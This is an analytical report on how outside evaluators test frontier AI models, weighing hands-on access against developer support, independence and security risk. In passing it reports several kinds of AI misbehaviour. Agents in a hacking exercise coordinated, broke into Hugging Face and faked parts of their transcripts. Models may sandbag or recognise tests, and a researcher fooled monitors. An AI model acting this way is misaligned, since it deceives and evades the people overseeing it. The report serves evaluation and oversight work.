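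However, the evaluator has to specify the right test, and may not know what that is until it has seen some results. For example, when SecureBio tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice and short-answer questions about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7 per cent and the helpful-only version 42.9 per cent, according to OpenAI. Refusals were rare or absent on questions of this kind, so removing them brought no benefit. On SecureBio's agentic tasks, the ordinary version refused every prompt, and only the helpful-only version showed what the model could do. An evaluator who asked the developer to run just one version would have underestimated GPT-5 on one of the two sets of tests.

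A developer may also run an outdated version of an outside test. In earlier system cards, OpenAI reported results on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model chose a single answer. SecureBio has since made the test harder by allowing several correct answers, and OpenAI adopted the new version on SecureBio's recommendation.

Expert support is the poorest substitute for hands-on access when an evaluator needs to follow up on a result. Suppose an evaluator with access needs an hour to read a result, revise the task and run it again, while a request to the developer takes a working day. In five eight-hour days, the evaluator can make 40 revisions with access and five by request. A developer could narrow the gap by assigning an engineer to the evaluator full-time, but the evaluator would still have to explain each idea before trying it. This discourages evaluators from trying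 half-formed guesses, even though doing so sometimes leads to a finding.

The evaluator must also trust that the staff used the right model and returned every run. The evaluator can check the procedure by having the staff repeat some tasks on a released model that it has already tested. If the results agree, the staff probably understood the instructions, but they may not have followed them on the unreleased model.

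### Briefings and documents

A developer can tell an evaluator about its internal tests in anything from yes-or-no answers to full transcripts, and the level of detail determines which errors the evaluator can catch. If a developer reports only that a model failed an internal hacking test, the evaluator learns little. If the developer adds that the model failed all 100 attempts, the evaluator can calculate that the model's success rate on such tasks is probably below about 3 per cent, provided that the attempts were independent. With the transcripts, the evaluator can also see whether the model tried and failed, refused, or ran into a broken tool.

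Full transcripts can replace much of what an evaluator would learn by watching the model. They are also risky to share, since they may describe pathogens or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the results, or giving the most hazardous reports only to evaluators with strong security. But transcripts cover only what the developer tried, so an evaluator who thinks a different prompt would have worked can't test it.

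Documents are weaker evidence about how well safeguards work. METR's progress report (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its researchers acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitoring systems with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitors could hardly have predicted either finding with confidence.

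Some questions depend more on briefings than on access to the model. METR chose not to assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the company. An evaluator would need to know what OpenAI lets the model do and who checks its work, and could not learn this from the model's test scores.

### Attestations

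METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows what attestations can add to testing. The evaluation lasted three weeks, and METR could read the model's reasoning in some of its tests. According to OpenAI, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and spread on its own outside human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold for some further development too.

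METR relied on three kinds of evidence. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. This fitted the existing trend and seemed far too short for the model to pose the dangers in question. The model's reasoning contained little evidence that it was hiding its abilities, and background information from OpenAI gave no new cause for concern.

METR identified the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI about them. One assumption was that training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to conceal misaligned reasoning. METR also assumed that its results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers had seen. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence to the contrary, and of no elicitation technique or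 internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

These answers understandably raised METR's confidence, because some of the questions are hard to answer through hands-on access. An evaluator could study a model's activations for weeks without learning whether the developer had trained it to hide its reasoning. On such points, the developer's attestation provides evidence that access would not.

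However, to judge how much weight to give an attestation, the evaluator needs to know how thoroughly the developer searched as well as what it found. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an undiscovered elicitation technique would overturn its negative result, and the developer truthfully states that it knows of no such technique. If the developer would have found the technique in 90 per cent of the cases where one existed, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 1.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If the developer has hardly looked and would have found it in only 30 per cent of those cases, the estimate should fall only to about 7.2 per cent.

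Even this calculation assumes that the developer is telling the truth. OpenAI gave similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR says it assumed they were true and did not independently verify them. OpenAI had earlier said that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. This time, according to METR's summary, it said that it had shared any such technique with METR. The new assurance is useful mainly to an evaluator who can try the technique on the model.

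Attestations were adequate for GPT-5 partly because the model seemed far from the dangers METR was assessing. METR said that models closer to concerning levels would require much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger elicitation by fine-tuning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered a time horizon under 20 hours too short for the model to pose catastrophic risks through the routes METR had studied. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours on a newer version of the test suite, even when cheating counted as failure. This left a much narrower margin than the one that had helped make unverified attestations acceptable in 2025.

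### Specialists who review methods

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss. Their review is the best-documented example of outsiders checking methods instead of repeating experiments. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data, methods and scaffolding, and an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI adds that it shared records of the model's test runs and that the process took several weeks.

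The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent and two of the other ten. The number adopted is a crude measure of influence, since a recommendation could concern a sentence in the paper or a whole new experiment. However, several of the adopted recommendations changed the experiments. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill from uncontaminated material, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger scaffolding.

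More relevant training data and better scaffolding both address weak elicitation. Without repeating the costly training themselves, the reviewers had evidently found places where OpenAI might have been underestimating the model. This is good evidence that methodology review can partly make up for the loss of access. It is less clear whether the changes affected the overall result, since OpenAI still concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

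The gpt-oss case involved joint testing as well as a review of methods. OpenAI did the expensive training, and Wallace and colleagues report that it and an outside organisation, SecureBio, then ran four of SecureBio's biology tests on the fine-tuned model. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

This division of work weakens the argument for using review alone. The cost of training is a good reason for the developer to do it, but testing the fine-tuned model afterwards costs far less. A developer could let evaluators use the model through a controlled interface, or run their tests for them. If it offers only a review, it needs a separate reason for withholding the model, such as the risk of misuse. Other researchers can repeat the gpt-oss experiment because the weights are public, but nobody outside the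 company can do that with a closed model.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version of the model. They rated how much the model would help someone with their experience compared with a novice. Experts may notice a missing step that automated scoring overlooks, but they estimated how a novice would fare without watching one try. The exercise also depended on OpenAI giving individual specialists hands-on access.

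### Can one kind of access replace another?

Charnock and colleagues make two claims about substitution that seem to conflict. Richer information or deeper access can partly offset a short testing period, but one kind of access apparently can't replace another.

The claim about time holds if the information saves work. Engineering help is then most useful when time is short. Suppose an evaluator has five days and would spend three setting up its software. A good guide that cuts setup to one day doubles the testing time, from two days to four. If the evaluator had 20 days, the same guide would increase testing time only from 17 days to 19.

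Other information takes time to use. METR examined the reasoning from 789 runs of GPT-5. One person spending ten minutes on each run would need about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR searched the runs with another AI model and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR also read some of the runs by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. An evaluator with five days might have managed only the automated search. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed information loses value when evaluators have too little time to study it.

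Deeper access can also save time by making each run more informative. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. If the evaluator asks each question once, random variation gives the score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.25 ÷ 200)). Asking each question ten times reduces this to 1.1 points. If the interface gives the probability of each possible answer, the evaluator can calculate the expected score after one pass, with no sampling error. For a model that reasons before answering, some sampling error remains, because the probabilities depend on its reasoning, which varies from run to run.

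This still trades more access for less time. Expert support can achieve the same result if the developer's staff run the test ten times or report the probabilities. But more information or precision can't give the evaluator the weeks it needs to design and build a new test, and those weeks are much of what it loses when time is short.

The claim that one kind of access can't substitute for another holds for the example of a backdoor. A developer's experts can warn an evaluator about a backdoor they know of, but if nobody knows about it, the evaluator needs some way to search for it, and white-box methods make the search easier. The same applies to any capability the developer has overlooked, because expert support passes on what the developer already knows.

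However, the claim is too strong as a general rule. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest that a developer worried about disclosing information could give deeper model access instead, which is a kind of substitution. A helpful-only version also saves an evaluator from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. Their scheme covers model access, information and time, but not tests that the developer's staff run on request, which are the closest substitute for hands-on access.

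Expert support replaces hands-on access best when the evaluator can say in advance exactly what it wants done, and worst when the evaluator has to choose each step based on the last result or wants to check whether the developer's own account is correct. The table shows how this applies to the main evaluation tasks if the developer's staff are competent and honest.

| Evaluation task | Can support replace access? | What the developer can provide | What the evaluator still lacks |
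|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a test measures the right skill | Fully | Test questions, scoring rules and the reasons for choosing them | Nothing important, unless the test behaves differently in practice |
| Running a fixed test many times | Fully | Staff who run it as specified and return every transcript | Proof that they used the right model and settings |
| Seeing past refusals on a fixed set of tasks | Fully | Runs on both the ordinary and helpful-only versions | The same proof |
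| Learning how the developer trained the model | Fully; access is a poor source for this | Training records, or attestations if records are too sensitive | With attestations, a way to check them |
| Eliciting the model's best performance | Partly | Harness guides, debugging and known techniques | The chance to compare the advice with its own methods |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Partly | Training to an agreed plan, a review of methods and tests of the result | The freedom to change the training as results come in |
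| Explaining why a model failed | Partly | Full transcripts, including raw reasoning | A way to test whether its explanation is correct |
| Coping with a short testing period | Partly | Faster set-up and summaries of internal results | Time to build new tests |
| Detecting deliberate underperformance | Partly | Raw reasoning, attestations about training and fine-tuning on request | A way to pursue its own suspicions |
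| Following an unexpected result through many quick changes | Hardly at all | Staff who respond quickly to requests | Speed, and the freedom to try unplanned ideas |
| Searching for dangers that the developer has overlooked | Not at all | Only a list of what it has already tried | The search itself |
| Checking independently that the developer's statements are true | Not at all | Only further statements and documents | Evidence that doesn't come from the developer |

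## Can an evaluation stay independent when the developer supplies the help?

Expert support can replace much of an evaluator's hands-on access if the developer's staff are competent and honest, but the evaluator often has to trust that they are. An outside biologist or programmer could make mistakes too but, unlike the developer, would have no stake in the model's release and no control over what else the evaluator sees.

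### How a developer's help can mislead

A developer decides what evidence to hand over, and can leave out most of it without meaning to. The clearest example comes from an incident investigation, not a capability evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when the agents coordinated on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

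The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. The investigators discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random from their copy of the message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a share of 30 per cent, which is small enough to distinguish a third of the record from nearly all of it. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a simpler search, which raised the coverage to slightly over 90 per cent. The investigators learned only after receiving these that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

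Evaluators who rely on the developer's help also tend to miss what the developer misses. Suppose the developer's team and an outside team would each overlook a certain danger one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25. If the outside team uses the developer's harness, elicitation advice and view of where the risks lie, the two teams will often overlook the same things, and the chance that both miss the danger rises towards one in five.

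The developer's tools can have the same effect. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

Conversations with staff can reveal blind spots if the evaluator can choose whom to talk to. A November 2026 agreement requires Apollo Research to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

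An evaluator can't fully check a test it didn't run. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, a batch of 50 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of containing no successes (0.98⁵⁰). If the developer's staff run three batches, the chance that at least one contains no successes is 74 per cent. An evaluator who receives only that batch can't tell that the others existed.

### Honest error and bad faith

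The staff in this example may have seen a success in the first batch, sincerely believed a bug caused it, and started again. The evaluator gets the same misleading result as if the staff had hidden the success on purpose, but different remedies work in the two cases.

Better experts, clearer instructions and complete logs all reduce honest error. But a developer acting in bad faith can edit the logs, run a weaker version of the model or withhold important transcripts, and skilled experts can help it hide the deception. Attestations also depend on the developer's honesty. An honest company's attestation conveys what the company believes, even if it is mistaken, while a dishonest company's is useful mainly because someone can later hold the company accountable for it.

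Much of the risk probably comes from bias rather than deliberate deception. Developer staff who want to meet a release date may spend days investigating an alarming result but accept a reassuring one immediately, skewing the evidence toward reassuring results.

Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and don't accuse the company of hiding anything. When they first asked for a fuller set of transcripts, they offered to proceed without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the data would take substantial extra time, but later collected most of it. The example suggests that selection can be a serious problem even when the developer cooperates.

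Evaluators cannot yet rule out deception by a determined developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on what the company says. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Current practice reaches the first level at best. For now, evaluators can realistically aim to catch honest errors and make bad faith difficult and risky.

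### Keeping the tests secret

Some tests lose their value once the developer knows them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem. The developer (M, for model owner) and the evaluator (E) each have a set of information they want to keep private (P) and a set they require from the other side (R). A privacy problem exists if one side requires something the other wants to keep private. It is mutual if this happens in both directions, meaning that P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty.

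The familiar conflict is over access. Evaluators want the helpful-only model, its internals and details of its training, all of which the developer wants to protect. A conflict over monitoring gets less attention. The developer wants assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and handling its secrets safely, but the easiest way to get it is to watch them work, which reveals their tests to the developer.

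A developer that has seen the tests could train on them, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in its training data. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would usually raise the score and make the model look more dangerous, which would do little to help a developer that wants to release it. It would also make comparisons with earlier models unreliable. A false negative is more likely if the developer trains the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. In a test of safeguards, both kinds of training would help the developer, because a filter trained on the evaluator's attacks would block them but might still miss others.

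Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised official tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. The comparison shows what a developer could do, but Bucknall and colleagues cite no AI company that has done it.

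Much of this problem remains even when evaluators have hands-on access. They typically use a closed model through an interface hosted by the developer, who could record every prompt. Some companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set. The EU Code of Practice bans developers from analysing evaluators' test runs, but an evaluator can't easily tell whether a developer complies.

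Expert support makes the problem worse, because the developer's staff have to see an evaluator's tests to run them. The evaluator can hold back its scoring rules and some of its tasks, but then the staff can't run those tasks or help debug them. Some biology and cybersecurity tests also contain hazardous information, so each extra person who handles them adds a security risk.

Bucknall and colleagues examine three technical and institutional remedies:

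- **A trusted intermediary.** A neutral organisation could see both the model and the tests, and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- **Cryptography.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Researchers have applied such proofs to audits, but only to protect the model, and their methods assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove that it wasn't recording an evaluator's prompts.
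- **Secure hardware.** A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. One early demonstration used enclaves to protect both sides, but it could only run benchmarks, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture.

Of the three options, only the intermediary could run a demanding evaluation soon, because the other two don't yet protect the long, improvised agentic tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

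Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also weaken the evaluation. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's researchers said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that evaluators could gain many of the same benefits from more access and information. The evaluators would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. This is the opposite of restricting access and offering expert help instead. It also isn't always practical, since an evaluator with five days doesn't have time to rediscover much. A sensible compromise is to accept the developer's help on one set of tasks and keep another set for the evaluator to run alone.

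### Who controls the published findings

An evaluator can do all its work independently and still lose control of its findings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems over a longer period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported "editorial independence" a few days later.

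On 5 October, however, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters. The companies feared that reports would expose trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to rivals. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

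The account comes from unnamed people, but neither company flatly denied it. Anthropic's exception is large, since a new evaluator has the least experience of the company and perhaps the most reason to avoid a dispute. OpenAI's position leaves open what counts as confidential. Another person told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. If a model is dangerous partly because of an unpublished training method, a developer that redacts the method may also remove the evidence for the warning.

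Existing contracts give developers considerable power over what evaluators publish. One that Reuters saw can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR wrote that, in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for confidentiality, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. But METR's independence depended on OpenAI choosing not to use its legal right, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

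Other agreements have let evaluators disclose less. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026 and gave the company a 61-page report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The public therefore could not judge how much was missing.

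### Dependence on the companies under test

Even if a contract guarantees an evaluator's freedom to publish, the developer doesn't have to invite that evaluator back. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

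Wijk and colleagues give unusually direct evidence of how relying on a developer's cooperation can affect a report. They knew that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and they say this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Readers can't measure the influence, and they know about it only because the investigators disclosed it.

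An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. METR and Redwood took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI in six days. METR has also disclosed that free use of models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

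A commercial evaluator can have a larger conflict. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter setting out minimum conditions, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They also asked for control over findings and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers signed the letter.

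*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. The waiting period would help, but it would also reduce the already very small number of qualified people available. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

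The developer's experts depend on it too, because it employs them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't settle the question. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for being candid, evaluators will learn less from their briefings, however expert the staff are.

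### Making support checkable

Logged and reproducible runs deal with selective reporting and faulty set-ups. The developer and the evaluator agree on the number of runs before testing starts. The system then numbers each run and records its settings and model version, so a missing run leaves a gap in the numbers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators match results to versions without learning anything about how the model works. Cryptography might eventually prove that the developer tested and released the same version.

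After the model is released, the evaluator can repeat some of the runs and compare success rates. It usually can't do this with the helpful-only version, which may never be released, even though that version's results often matter most. A log can also be wrong even if nobody at the company has altered it. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained tool results that the agents had faked, though the fakes were small and easy to spot.

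Spot checks help an evaluator detect errors that the logs don't reveal. The developer hands over all its results, and the evaluator picks some at random and repeats those tests on the model itself. If 10 per cent of the results are faulty, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent are faulty, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Spot checks will therefore probably catch a broken harness, which spoils many runs, but could easily miss a single hidden success. The evaluator has to choose the sample after it receives the results, since the developer's staff could otherwise take special care over the runs they expected it to check. It also needs to repeat each task several times, because results vary from run to run. This requires some hands-on access, but one supervised day with the model may be enough to check weeks of the developer's work.

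The financial conflict would be smaller if neither the developer nor the evaluator paid the specialists. A foundation or a government could fund engineers to run the evaluator's tests on the developer's premises. If these engineers kept the tasks from the developer's staff, they could also serve as the trusted intermediary and solve much of the secrecy problem. They would still need the developer's permission to enter, and they would know less about the model than the people who built it, so the evaluator would still need the developer's engineers for elicitation advice.

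Evaluators can include a statement about major redactions so that readers know whether the developer removed anything that would change their view of the findings. The Hugging Face report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no further information important to the conclusions. OpenAI did limit the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Such a statement protects readers only if the evaluator can write it without the developer's approval.

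A list of what the developer withheld shows readers which evidence the evaluator never saw. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI goes some way towards this. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then tell which questions Apollo answered and which it could not pursue.

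A redaction statement or a list doesn't show readers the missing evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a danger. But even the full version covers only what the evaluator knew to ask for. Without a copy of the message board, Wijk and colleagues might never have discovered how many transcripts were missing.

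## How large is the security risk of access, and how can it be weighed against a missed danger?

Restricting an evaluator's access makes the evaluation less accurate and, even with expert support, less independent. Developers usually defend the restriction on security grounds. That defence is sound only if access would create more risk than it removes, so judging it requires estimating both.

### Seven ways access can go wrong

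In their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Hurel and colleagues divide the security risks of evaluator access into seven categories. They illustrate each with a recent case, though most of the cases didn't involve evaluators.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An attacker gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models in the second way |
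| Capability reconstruction | An attacker learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | A former Google employee faced US charges of stealing AI trade secrets |
| Model manipulation | An attacker changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor | The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have trained an open model on data about malicious software |
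| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An attacker gets around the safeguards without changing the model | Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's login | Thieves used access tokens from a chatbot to reach the data of Salesforce customers |
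| Access persistence | An account stays open after the evaluation, and someone exploits it | A contractor left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone |

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their example is a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and automate attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts are familiar cybersecurity problems, but they make every other risk worse because they let an attacker do whatever the evaluator could.

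The LLaMA leak comes closest to the situation of an outside evaluator. In February 2023, Meta sent approved researchers the whole model, including its weights, and someone then published it. But evaluators of closed models don't normally receive the weights.

### Which kinds of access carry the most risk

Hurel and colleagues then rate eight kinds of access against the seven categories and weaponisation, in what they call the Access–Risk Matrix. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of attack and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly. The table lists the high ratings.

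| Kind of access | Access levels | Rated high for |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | AL1–AL2 | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals, including by fine-tuning | AL2–AL3 | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | AL1–AL2 | Nothing |
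| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and scaffolding | AL1–AL2 | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and their high ratings clearly support this. They also conclude that prompting and evaluation data carry the lowest risk overall. It isn't clear that the high ratings support this, because configuration has none and the study gives no rule for combining the ratings within a row.

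Fine-tuning falls into the riskiest row, although it is one of the best ways to find abilities that prompts don't reveal. But the row covers very different things. Hurel and colleagues describe model manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers affects no other users unless the developer releases that copy. The evaluator could still misuse the copy, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals, so the high weaponisation rating applies even where the high manipulation rating doesn't.

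The matrix also has no row for the helpful-only model. Access to it would fall under sending prompts and reading outputs, which is supposedly among the safest kinds of access. Because someone could easily misuse this model, developers who use the matrix should rate access to it separately.

### What the ratings can show

Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 experts, in the workshops or individually, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how serious these risks appear. The study doesn't read like an argument for restriction, though, since the first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical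 evaluation.

Research in this field usually relies on expert discussion. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, an earlier report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also produced a matrix of risks by degree of access. It drew on six months of closed meetings, a survey and interviews. Expert groups are good at listing what could go wrong, but they have few incidents from which to estimate how often it does.

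The ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, but they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

They also didn't consider government testers or open models. They concentrated on harm that people cause, which leaves out accidents like those described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which models under test got into real computer systems.

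A developer can use the matrix as a checklist. If an evaluator asks for log-probabilities, for example, the developer can look up which attacks the log-probabilities might assist and guard against them. To decide whether to grant the request, the developer also needs some idea of how likely a leak is.

### How much risk an evaluator adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company may not notice or announce a theft. The report adds that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

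The strongest reason to keep evaluators out is that every extra person is a possible insider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and notes that RAND, a US research organisation, recommended reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. But this warning mainly concerns people who already work at the company. RAND's study, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, found 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, and keeping evaluators out would leave many of them open.

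A recent breach shows that people can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group in a private online chat reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group apparently kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

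Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 40 companies so that they could improve their security. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on access and national security, advises distinguishing in this debate between governments, independent evaluators, and the defenders who use models to find security flaws. The Mythos partners were defenders. Giving access to so many people made a leak likely, which would not be true of giving it to a team of 20 evaluators.

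Suppose each person with access has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak. Adding 20 evaluators then raises the chance of at least one leak by about 0.2 percentage points, whether 2,000 people already have access to a model or only 50 employees can use its helpful-only version. The chance rises from 18.1 to 18.3 per cent in the first case and from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent in the second. The more important difference between the cases is what would leak, because the helpful-only version could do more harm than a version that thousands of people already use.

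### Public danger and commercial loss

The matrix doesn't separate leaks that would endanger the public from leaks that would mainly cost the developer money. For example, its high rating for accidental exposure of a model's internals covers both the loss of weights and the loss of design secrets.

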